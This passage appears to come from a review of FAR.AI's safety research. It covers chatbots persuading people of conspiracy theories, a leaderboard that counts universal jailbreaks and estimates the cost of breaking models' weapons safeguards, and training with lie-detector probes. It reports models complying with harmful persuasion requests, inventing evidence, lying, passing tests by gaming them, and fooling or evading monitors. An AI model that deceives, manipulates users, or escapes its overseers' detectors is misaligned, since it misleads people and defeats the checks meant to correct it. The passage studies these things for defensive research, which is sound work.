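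Kowal, Timm and colleagues repeated the test the following February for *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026) and found that the improvement had lasted at two of the three companies. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on the harmful topics, but they still argued for most conspiracy theories, refusing only 15% to 20% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including those about mass murder and child sexual abuse. Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35% of requests on the same topics.

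Gemini 3 Pro's result depended heavily on a setting that controls how much the model reasons before answering. The model attempted persuasion on about 90% of the harmful topics at the low setting and about 25% at the high one. The setting made no difference for GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5. Less insistent instructions lowered Gemini 3 Pro's rate to 75%.

Over the previous year, the rate for Gemini Pro had risen and fallen sharply between releases. This weakens the case that FAR.AI's disclosure led to a lasting fix at Google, because the drop that followed could be another fluctuation. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, did much better than Gemini 3 Pro, which also suggests that Google was not keeping this behavior consistent across models. OpenAI and Anthropic got the rate close to zero, so the problem can be fixed.

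Google also found, in its safety report, that Gemini 3 Pro was more likely than earlier models to attempt manipulation, but found no evidence that it was better at it. Kowal and colleagues object that the odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled in Google's tests, and that there were too few data to rule out chance. They think the model had most likely become more effective. They are right that the lack of a significant result is not reassuring, but the margins of error are so wide that the data barely support their conclusion either.

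### Whether the persuasion works

Some harmful beliefs are mild enough to study in people. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it. They then discussed it with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it, and rated their belief again.

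GPT-4o raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against. The researchers ran one experiment with a version whose safeguards they had removed (1,092 people) and another with the standard version (814 people). They detected no advantage for the truth in either, so the standard safeguards offered little protection.

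In a third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information. Its arguments for conspiracies then raised belief by just 4.6 points, while its arguments against them worked as well as before. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model presented the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. The remaining effect is harder to prevent because a model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, which fact-checking each statement would not catch.

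The last experiment, with 1,272 people, used four newer models with their normal safeguards. The instructions allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model told to argue for the conspiracy | Followed the instruction | False claims | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
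| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theory despite its instructions, and people believed the theory less afterward. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 is consistent with the APE retest, in which its predecessor refused to promote violence but agreed to argue for most conspiracy theories. Claude also changed people's beliefs the most while making far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini, so making more false claims did not make a model more convincing.

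People who read a correction right after the conversation typically believed the conspiracy theory less than they had at the start. Participants also wrote mock social media posts and rated how likely they were to share them. Arguments against a conspiracy theory changed these posts a great deal, while arguments for one changed them very little, so people seem to be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they privately believe.

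All the participants started out unsure, so the experiments show how easily a chatbot can sway undecided people but don't test whether it could convert a firm skeptic. A conspiracy theory is also much easier to accept than a call to violence. Still, the results make it hard to dismiss APE by arguing that attempts at persuasion have no effect.

### The risk of helping attackers

Publishing a weakness can help attackers exploit it. If a report shows that a model's safeguards fail nearly every time, after minutes of work, attackers can use it to choose their model. Struppek and colleagues describe how FAR.AI's disclosure practice responds to this risk. FAR.AI reports weaknesses to the developer when the developer can fix them. It tells the wider community about those that remain unfixed or cannot be fixed, so that companies using the model, policymakers and other researchers can act on them.

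Disclosure for commercial models works much as it does in computer security. FAR.AI told OpenAI about the flaw in GPT-5's safeguards before release and delayed publishing details until after a waiting period. It planned the same for its tests of layered attacks on Claude Opus 4. The company then has time to fix the flaw, and a reason to, because the details will be published. However, FAR.AI's account of the Gemini 3 Pro retest does not mention warning Google, although Google could change that model.

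The argument is harder to make for open-weight models, because a waiting period cannot fix copies that people already have. The quickest attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was already circulating on social media, so attackers learned little they could not have found themselves. Businesses deciding whether to build on the model, and governments deciding how to treat such releases, probably learned more. That reasoning would not justify publishing a new and equally easy attack in full. FAR.AI outlined its own two attacks without printing the text.

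The safety-gap toolkit is a more difficult case because it is free software that strips safeguards from open-weight models. It is meant to push developers toward safeguards that survive tampering, much as standard attacks spurred research on image classifiers. Its methods were already known, and a capable attacker could have assembled them without FAR.AI, but the toolkit does save less capable attackers some effort.

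In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks privately to AI companies, even though companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. They want the industry to adopt the norms of responsible disclosure that cybersecurity developed decades ago. FAR.AI already has working relationships with several large developers, so the change would matter most to researchers without such relationships.

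## The AI Security Leaderboard and the minimum standard for safeguards

The attacks and requests in FAR.AI's earlier tests varied from model to model, so nobody could use the results to compare companies. The companies mostly compared each new model with its predecessor. On July 29, 2026, FAR.AI launched the AI Security Leaderboard, which runs the same attacks against every model and estimates what it would cost an attacker to break each one. The first edition ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

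### How the test works

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software that combines them. They tested 1,500 of the more than 100 million valid combinations. The software picked 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500 from techniques that tend to work, without tuning them to any particular model. Each combination's wording is fixed in advance rather than adapted to the model's answers.

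The harmful requests cover five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain has 72 requests. Half are technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use, and half are simpler requests with an obviously harmful aim. Two outside experts reviewed each technical question. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where the same knowledge often has industrial uses.

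Running every candidate on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in stages. They first tried each candidate on eight requests in each domain and continued only in domains where at least four succeeded. The candidate then had to succeed on at least half of a larger set of 24, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. A candidate that did this in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak.

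A language model grades each answer on whether it complies, whether it addresses the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. An answer counts as a success only if it scores high enough on all three. FAR.AI's red team graded 600 answers by hand and rechecked every case where the grader disagreed. After this recheck, the grader matched the human verdict 89% of the time. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers but missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. The recheck could only improve these figures, because it skipped the cases where the grader and the human might both have been wrong.

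The grader's missed answers can push a working jailbreak below the 75% threshold. If the grader missed 23.6% of every candidate's harmful answers, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76% and barely pass. In biology, where the grader missed a third, the same jailbreak would score about 67% and fail. The real effect is probably smaller, since the best jailbreaks should get detailed answers that are easier to recognize. Still, the published counts are probably too low, and a count of zero is less reassuring in biology than elsewhere.

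### Results

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random candidates | In 500 expert-guided candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expert guidance raised the share of candidates that worked from 6% to 77% against Grok and from 2% to 46% against Gemini. Someone with that experience would need one or two tries on average. The expert's candidates did well in almost exactly the same domains as the random ones, with a rank correlation of 0.93, so the expert did not find new kinds of weakness.

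*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* overstates one result when it says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every domain tested. Neither set of candidates contained a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, and the universal jailbreaks that random search found tended to work in only one domain.

Grok and Gemini also had their strongest outer defenses in biology. When the researchers submitted harmful requests without a jailbreak, both systems blocked more than 80% of the biology requests before the model started to answer, but none of the requests about explosives or cyberattacks. Random search then found no universal jailbreak in biology for either system. It looks as though both companies knew how to build a useful filter but had not extended it to the other domains. Such filters cannot fully explain resistance to jailbreaks, however, because GPT-5.6 Sol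 blocked fewer than 3% of the chemical requests before answering and still withstood the jailbreak attempts.

Among the earlier versions the team tested, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks. Grok 4.3 had ten in biology under expert guidance. Grok 4.5 had none there, but did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. Anthropic and OpenAI may have had a small advantage, since both had already worked with FAR.AI on flaws in earlier models and may have been better prepared for its team's preferred techniques.

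### From success rates to dollars

The headline cost is the money spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The averages imply that the random search cost about $3,650 for Grok (63 jailbreaks at $58 each) and $5,000 for Gemini (18 at $278 each). With 1,000 candidates, that is $3.65 per candidate for Grok and $5.00 for Gemini. About one candidate in 16 worked against Grok, compared with one in 56 against Gemini. Grok was cheaper to break mainly because working jailbreaks were 3.5 times as common.

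Both averages are subject to chance. A standard 95% interval for 63 successes in 1,000 runs is about 50 to 80, which puts Grok's cost between about $45 and $75. For Gemini's 18, the interval is about 11 to 28, or $175 to $440. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so an appendix to the technical report estimates the cost of finding the first. It imagines an attacker who works through the candidates in random order and stops at the first success:

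*cost = c · r · (1 / w) · d*

Here *c* is the average price of one request, *r* the average number of requests per candidate, *w* the chance that a randomly chosen candidate is universal, and *d* a correction for near-duplicates.

The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. The remaining candidates are tried on more requests, for a total of 103, and must succeed on at least 75%. A standard calculation gives 103 as the number of trials needed to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75%. For each candidate, the researchers multiply the chance of passing the first test by the chance of passing the second, and *w* is the average of these products. They also mark down candidates with middling success rates, which makes little difference to the result.

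As an invented example, suppose that out of 1,000 candidates, 20 are sure to pass both tests, 80 pass only the first, and the rest fail the first. Then *w* is 0.02, and the attacker tries 50 candidates on average. Each candidate takes eight requests, and the one in ten that pass the first test take another 95, so *r* is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5. The attacker therefore makes 875 requests on average, which cost $87.50 at ten cents each.

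The last step allows for jailbreaks that are really versions of one idea. The overlap between two candidates is the number of techniques they share divided by the number of different techniques in the two together, leaving out any that every candidate uses. For *n* equally good candidates with the same overlap *ρ* between each pair, the correction comes to

*d = 1 + (n − 1) · ρ*

With 20 working candidates and an overlap of 0.1, *d* is 2.9, and the estimate rises from $87.50 to about $254.

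This correction is hard to justify as part of the price. Timm and colleagues argue that one slightly bigger needle is harder to find in a haystack than many scattered ones. But an attacker who draws at random from this pool will find one of the 20 working candidates just as quickly whether they are alike or different. Their similarity matters more to the developer, who might be able to block all 20 with one fix.

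The appendix gives these estimates for the two models that broke:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | None found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | None found | $393 | $316 | $581 |

The prices depend a good deal on the method used to calculate them. The launch announcement called cyber Grok's weakest domain, at an average of $24 per jailbreak, but in the appendix cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. The ranking of the models is much more reliable than any single price. Grok is cheaper to break than Gemini by either method, and the order of the models stayed the same when the researchers varied the settings of the calculation.

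All the prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, including its collection of techniques and its automatic grader. Someone without it would have to build a substitute or judge the answers by hand. The prices also don't account for the chance that a company notices hundreds of weapons requests from one account and closes it. Timm and colleagues say the figures are useful for comparing models, not as the actual price of an attack.

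### What zero successes can show

The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so dividing by the number found would give an infinite cost. But a search of 1,000 candidates can easily miss a rare jailbreak. If a share *p* of all candidates worked, the chance of finding none in 1,000 would be *(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The researchers can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than three candidates in 1,000 work, and that an attacker would need at least 334 tries on average to find one.

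It is less clear how the report converts 334 tries to dollars, and the published version doesn't list the prices per request behind its $14,200 bound. The bound works out to about $43 per try. At the prices of the Grok and Gemini searches, 334 tries would cost only about $1,200 to $1,700. Claude and GPT may be more expensive to run, but the report gives the same $14,200 for Grok in biology. It also gives that figure for an attacker who skips the eight-request test, although skipping it made every other estimate about five to eleven times higher.

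FAR.AI's claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold depends on this bound, which makes the claim less certain than the ranking. The report also describes $14,200 as the least an attacker would have to spend, but the formula gives the average spend. If three candidates in 1,000 worked, an attacker would have about a one-in-four chance of finding one within the first 100.

### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

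FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered attack from this family can reliably get practical help with weapons of mass harm or cyberattacks. This is much less than the protection a model ought to have, which is difficult to determine because attackers vary and look for the weakest point.

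A model that fails can be broken with mostly public techniques that take few resources and that other companies already block. This shows that its developer could do better, however the model fares against other attacks. A model that passes has only withstood these particular attacks, and may still be vulnerable to more skilled attackers.

The launch announcement suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, use it to decide which models need closer testing, and refer to it in international agreements. It is best suited to choosing models for closer testing. A purchasing rule would in practice treat a pass as a certificate, which FAR.AI says it is not. The standard is also based on what the leading companies have already achieved, not on how much protection the risks require, so it can show that one company has fallen behind but not that the whole industry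 is doing too little.

### The five recommendations

Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defense. One monitors the model's written reasoning, which can reveal that the model is about to comply with a harmful request even if its final answer hides the content. Another uses small classifiers to look for signs of dangerous output in the model's internal activity. These may be harder to fool than a filter that checks only text. According to The Cognitive Revolution, progress in both kinds of monitoring is one reason Gleave became more optimistic about defenses.

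The third recommendation is to put independent filters on requests and answers. These should detect disguised text and check the whole conversation, since someone can spread a harmful request over several messages. The fourth is to train the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, so that a user cannot simply tell it to drop its safety rules. Finally, developers should test combinations of jailbreaks as well as single ones, and turn each new discovery into a reusable test.

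These are sensible suggestions, but the leaderboard does not show which of them protected Claude and GPT, because the researchers never added or removed a layer. They relied on what companies have published and on their own experience attacking models. FAR.AI says existing methods can fix every weakness it found. That may be true, but the best safeguards took more than a year of work. Anthropic deployed its filters in May 2025, and OpenAI followed in July.

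Stricter safeguards can also block legitimate work. Claude Fable 5's system blocked every harmful request before the model answered, even without a jailbreak. The test contained no harmless requests, so it did not measure how many ordinary chemistry or security questions the same filters block, and a system that refused everything would tie for first place. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

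### Attacks that adapt

The biggest omission is adaptive attacks, in which a person or program reads the model's response and revises the next attempt. FAR.AI left these out because running such a search for every candidate and request would cost too much, though it acknowledges they can work well against the best-defended models. The excluded attacks include FAR.AI's own attack on layered filters, which had beaten a test system 71% of the time.

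In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Claude models with fixed and adaptive attacks on 7,826 harmful requests. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. A family of fixed attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 in 17 of 46,956 attempts, or 0.04%. The best adaptive attack succeeded on 5% of the requests. Successful adaptive attacks usually needed only one or two revisions.

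This is compatible with FAR.AI's result. A 5% success rate is far below the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak, and Franco's requests included much milder harms than weapons. But an attacker who wants one particular answer doesn't need a universal jailbreak.

Human experts have done even better. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies measured robustness by how long a jailbreak takes to develop. Over six months, that time rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models, but the institute still broke every system it tested.

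Longer conversations are another weak point. FAR.AI's candidates could include follow-up messages, but only ones written in advance. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) concludes that a model's resistance to a single message poorly predicts its resistance over a conversation. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in Cisco's tests, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with one message and 24.7% over several, while the rate for Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.1% to 73.4%.

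Auditors from the US Government Accountability Office also covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that all four refused at first, but that the auditors eventually obtained information they judged usable for planning attacks. Four tests are too few to rank the chatbots, but they are a reminder that Claude and GPT's clean results apply only to the attacks FAR.AI ran.

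### Google's objection

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. SpaceXAI did not respond to a request for comment.

Shah has a point, because FAR.AI's graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but no specialist checked whether they were correct or would help someone build a weapon. Timm and colleagues cite research suggesting that the most capable models lose little of their ability when jailbroken, and they plan to measure this in later editions. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Google, proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks. The scale grades jailbreaks by how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026,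 *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The leaderboard partly covers the last two but not the first.

Differences in severity might make Gemini's failures less dangerous than their number suggests, but the objection does not explain why the same 1,500 candidates produced 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for Claude or GPT.

### Newer models

FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as companies released new models, but does not appear to have published a second edition by early December 2026. All four companies have released newer models since the July tests. The first edition left out open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose safeguards Struppek and colleagues had broken in May.

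A company's good result may not carry over to its next model. Franco found that Claude Fable 5.1 was easier to jailbreak than Fable 5. An attack that rewrites each request once, without seeing any response, succeeded on 7.6% of requests to Fable 5.1 and 0.4% of requests to Fable 5. Franco used a different attacking model for the Fable 5.1 tests, which may explain part of the increase. The attack would count as a fixed attack under FAR.AI's definition, so an updated leaderboard could include it.

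Another ranking, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, gives some idea of where the newer models stand. It estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November the estimate was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so Google still trailed OpenAI on that test.

Grok may have improved more. The security company F5 keeps its own index, and its August results, reported in *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), agreed with FAR.AI's. Claude Fable 5 entered the index at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. F5 Labs' later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 High third. F5 uses different attacks, so Grok 4.7 could still fail FAR.AI's test.

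## Training models with lie detectors

A model can learn to mislead people without anyone telling it to. Developers often train chatbots on human ratings, and a rater who misses a false statement may prefer a convincing lie to an honest answer. Chris Cundy of FAR.AI explains in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (2025) that tricking a user is sometimes easier than solving the user's problem. Experts would catch more lies, but paying them to check every answer would be too expensive, so FAR.AI has studied whether a lie detector can pick out the answers they should check.

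FAR.AI's larger worry is a model that deceives its testers and then does harm after release, according to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop*, an account of a February 2026 meeting.

### How a lie detector works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. FAR.AI's detector takes the list *h* from the middle layer at the end of an answer and computes

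*score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))*

where *w·h* is a weighted sum of the activations. Researchers choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* by fitting the formula to answers that they already know to be truthful or deceptive. The score lies between 0 and 1, and the detector flags any answer that scores above a chosen threshold. Researchers call a simple classifier of this kind a probe.

A detector's true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of lies it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest answers it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. In FAR.AI's first study, the detector caught about 68% of lies when it flagged 0.1% of honest answers, about 91% when it flagged 1%, and more than 99% only when it flagged over 10%.

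Other researchers had reported similar accuracy. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a probe detected 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary chat. The researchers still considered this too weak to be a robust defense against deception.

### The SOLiD protocol

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a procedure called SOLiD, short for Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors. It is a form of preference learning, in which a model learns from raters' choices between two answers. SOLiD has five steps:

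1. Experts label a small sample of answers as truthful or deceptive, and the developer trains a lie detector on them.
2. The detector scores every answer in a much larger collection of paired answers.
3. Flagged answers go to an expert. The rest go to a cheaper rater, who may prefer a lie.
4. The ratings determine which answer in each pair counts as the better one.
5. The developer trains the model on these preferences.

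The last step can be off-policy or on-policy. In off-policy training, the model learns from existing answers. The study's off-policy method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely. In on-policy training, the model writes new answers as it learns, and a reward model trained on the preferences scores them. This reward model corresponds to the judge in Gleave's 2023 argument. The study's on-policy method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates eight answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

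Both methods can include KL regularization, the penalty Gleave described in 2023 for drifting away from a starting model. Here, the researchers had already briefly fine-tuned the starting model on the preferred answers.

### How the detection rate changes the reward

Cundy and Gleave simulated the raters instead of hiring people. An unflagged lie earns a reward of 2, a truthful answer earns 1, and a flagged lie earns −1. If *R_t* is the reward for the truthful answer in a pair and *R_d* the reward for the deceptive one, the simulated raters prefer the truth with probability

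*e^(R_t) / (e^(R_t) + e^(R_d))*

They therefore choose an unflagged lie over the truth about 73% of the time, and a flagged lie about 12% of the time.

Suppose a model tells 100 lies and the detector catches 80 of them. The model's total reward for the lies is 80 × (−1) + 20 × 2 = −40, or −0.4 per lie, well below the reward of 1 for telling the truth. If the detector catches only 30, the total is 30 × (−1) + 70 × 2 = 110, or 1.1 per lie, slightly more than the reward for the truth. With a detection rate of *t*, the average reward per lie is 2 − 3*t*, which equals the reward for the truth when *t* is one third.

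A developer could instead have the experts check answers at random. In the study's data, half of all answers were lies, so SOLiD needed about 54,600 expert labels for 120,000 answers. That many random checks would also have given honest answers a higher average reward than lies. The detector is more useful when lies are rare. If one answer in ten is a lie, a detector trained on fewer examples could catch 80% of the lies with about 18,000 expert labels in total. The same number of random checks would catch only 15% of them, and the average reward for a lie would be 1.55.

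These averages hold if the detector keeps catching the same share of lies as the model changes. The experiments tested what happens when the model can adapt.

### The 2025 study

For the experiments, Cundy and Gleave created DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 conversations written by language models. Each contains background facts given to an AI assistant, a user's question, and both a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, the assistant's records show that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

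In this study, a lie is any answer that contradicts the facts in the conversation, whatever the reason. The researchers trained their detector on 5% of the conversations and mostly used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' answers were deceptive, and its judgments matched people's 91% of the time.

A high detection rate made the biggest difference. Models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector caught 60% to 70% of lies during labeling, but in less than 25% when it caught more than 80%. The break-even point of one third was therefore far too optimistic. Cundy and Gleave think a good detector works because it leaves too few rewarded lies in the training data for the reward model to learn much from them.

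Off-policy training also reduced lying. According to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), FAR.AI's summary of the study, models trained with DPO, an off-policy method, lied about half as often on average as those trained with GRPO. At realistic detection rates, the DPO models lied less than 25% of the time. A model that doesn't generate its own answers during training gets less feedback on which answers the reward model favors.

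Finally, when the detector detected about 68% of lies, strengthening the KL penalty cut the share of lies after GRPO from as much as 95% to as little as 25%. The penalty mattered much less at a detection rate of 91%.

The original Llama model lied in 22% of its answers before any of this training, so a result of "less than 25%" may mean only that training did not make the model worse. Many of the original model's lies came in conversations where, according to the background facts, outsiders had taken control of the assistant and were forcing it to lie. Some runs did better, including one GRPO model trained with a 95% detection rate, which lied in 8% of its answers.

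Two of the three conditions also conflict with how developers train their best models. On-policy methods usually produce more capable models than DPO, and developers of reasoning models have been using weaker and weaker KL penalties. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that the penalty they used may be impractical for leading models. The detector's accuracy is therefore the condition developers could most easily meet.

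It was also unclear whether the method would still work in larger models. Their activations make lies easier to detect, but a better reward model might learn more from the few lies the detector misses. When the researchers used a stronger reward model, training needed a detection rate of about 75% to produce mostly honest models, compared with about 60% for the ordinary one. Tests on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend.

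### Larger models in the 2026 study

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to five Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion. The team trained all of them with a variant of GRPO and automatically adjusted the KL penalty so that models of every size drifted about equally far from their starting points. A fixed penalty would have restrained some sizes more than others.

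The main measure was undetected deception, the share of a model's answers that are lies missed by a detector with a fixed threshold. At a detection rate of 99% during labeling, this share fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The figure for the largest model comes from a single training run, but the downward trend at detection rates of 80% and above remains significant without it. The trend was noisier in Qwen models, though clear at 90% and 99%. The evidence for a trend in either family is weak at lower detection rates.

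Better detection explains only part of this improvement. At detection rates up to 80%, larger reward models were better at learning the cheap raters' preference for unflagged lies, which by itself should have made the trained models less honest. But larger models lied less after the initial fine-tuning, and the KL penalty kept them close to that starting point. In most of the experiments, the starting model's honesty and the reward model's preferences had roughly equal effects on the result. The trend is encouraging for training large models that are already fairly honest, but it is weaker evidence about large models that start out deceptive.

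Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested SOLiD-Defer, a version that rejects every flagged answer without asking an expert. Cundy and Gleave had calculated that this would save about 48,600 expert reviews in their setup. At detection rates of 90% or more, SOLiD-Defer had an undetected deception rate of about 10% to 20%, similar to the full protocol's.

### Matching the detector to the training data

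The good results depended on a detector whose training examples resembled the answers it had to check. The researchers also trained detectors on two other collections. MASK contains 1,000 examples in which a model is under pressure to lie, and TrueFalseFacts contains 612 simple factual statements. They then used these detectors on DolusChat, with thresholds set to catch 90% of lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues give these false positive rates:

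| Detector's training data | Honest Llama answers flagged | Honest Qwen answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | Not reported |

The models trained with these mismatched detectors were about as honest as the others. However, a protocol that sends half of all honest answers to experts saves little money.

A subtler mismatch caused the same problem. A detector trained on answers written by other companies' models flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's honest answers when set to a high detection rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues advise developers to invest in varied, representative examples for the detector before applying the method to larger models.

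SOLiD-Defer might avoid the extra cost because it uses no experts after the detector is trained. In one test, it worked as well as the full protocol even with a mismatched detector that flagged up to about half of the honest answers. FAR.AI still recommends it only where false positives are rare. Early results in the 2025 study had suggested that deception rises again when SOLiD-Defer rejects many honest answers.

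DolusChat is also an easy test in that every lie contradicts something written in the conversation. A language model can therefore spot the lie by reading the text, probably better than a probe can. Probes should be most useful when the evidence is missing from the text. *Telling FIBS* (2026) gives some support for this. With false positives held to 1%, its best probes flagged more steps of sabotage by AI agents than a strong language model monitoring the agents did. The probes were still improving at about 153,000 training examples, which fits FAR.AI's advice about data.

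### Whether training spoils the detector

Many safety researchers think developers should not use tools like lie detectors in training at all. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 version of the objection: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training on such tools "the most forbidden technique". The objection is an application of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. A bad result is a useful warning when a developer uses a lie detector only to test finished models, but if the detector has also shaped the training, a good result may mean only that the model has learned to pass.

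Training a model with a lie detector can teach it to escape detection, but Hollinsworth and colleagues report that *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a FAR.AI study from February 2026, found conditions that suppress this.

The 2025 results support the objection on one important point. When a trained model lied, the detector almost never caught it at the threshold used in training. A developer who used the same detector for the final safety test would therefore learn almost nothing from a pass. Cundy and Gleave recommend a separate monitor that plays no part in the labeling.

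Training a new detector may not be enough. Hollinsworth and colleagues retrained theirs on the finished models' activations and found about as much undetected deception as before. The separate monitor should therefore probably use a different method, such as reading the model's written reasoning.

Other research is more encouraging. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites an experiment in which a probe stayed largely reliable even though its score counted toward the model's reward, as long as training did not backpropagate through the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that a Qwen model trained against deception probes was more honest under pressure. It also compares fixed probes with probes that researchers keep updating, and tests whether the trained property remains detectable.

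Keeping a detector out of training does not guarantee that it will work, either. *Did you lie?* (2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, tested four detectors on 31 open-weight models. When models were prompted to lie, all four detectors worked better on the more capable ones. But the three that relied on activations or word probabilities did much worse on models that researchers had trained to hide something. The objection to using detectors in training depends on there being a trustworthy test to protect, and there may not be one yet for trained deception.

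### FAR.AI's case for lie detectors

FAR.AI's deception team set out its position in March 2026 in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. White-box tools examine a model's internal activity, while black-box monitors examine only what it writes. The team argues that developers cannot trust tests of a model's alignment if the model can deceive them. With a reliable lie detector, developers could find a failure, change the training and test again.

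The team built several models to show how black-box monitoring can fail. One judged safety accurately on nearly everything but always approved its own answers about bioweapons, even without a label showing which model wrote them. Another wrote programs that passed only the given test case and persuaded a weaker monitor to accept them. A probe, by contrast, is too simple to have its own goals or follow a persuasive argument.

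The essay also argues that ordinary training is less likely to defeat probes than black-box monitors. A model uses its internal representations for many tasks, so suppressing them tends to damage its abilities, and training usually puts more pressure on its outputs than on its activations. This doesn't show that probes hold up well enough, however. The team writes that "the research is not there yet" on using lie detectors to make models honest, as opposed to checking whether they are.

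This is a sensible limit for now. The essay's best argument is that developers need tests they can trust, and training on the detector used in those tests puts that trust at risk. SOLiD is still worth studying because human raters already reward some lies, and leaving the detector out of training doesn't stop that. A developer who tries SOLiD needs a second check that has been shown to catch lies in trained models.

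Even a perfect lie detector would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) questions the assumption that deception requires a false statement. Anthropic notes that a lie detector scores only what a model asserts, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o still swayed people when instructed to use only accurate information. Even with a perfect detector, SOLiD would not penalize those answers if every sentence in them was true.

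## Interpretability and other research lines

FAR.AI had tried to learn from models' internal activity before it worked on lie detectors. In November 2023, it described its research as a range of bets on early-stage ideas and planned to scale up the most successful ones. Robustness grew into a large program and deception later became another, while several other bets stayed small.

### Codebook features

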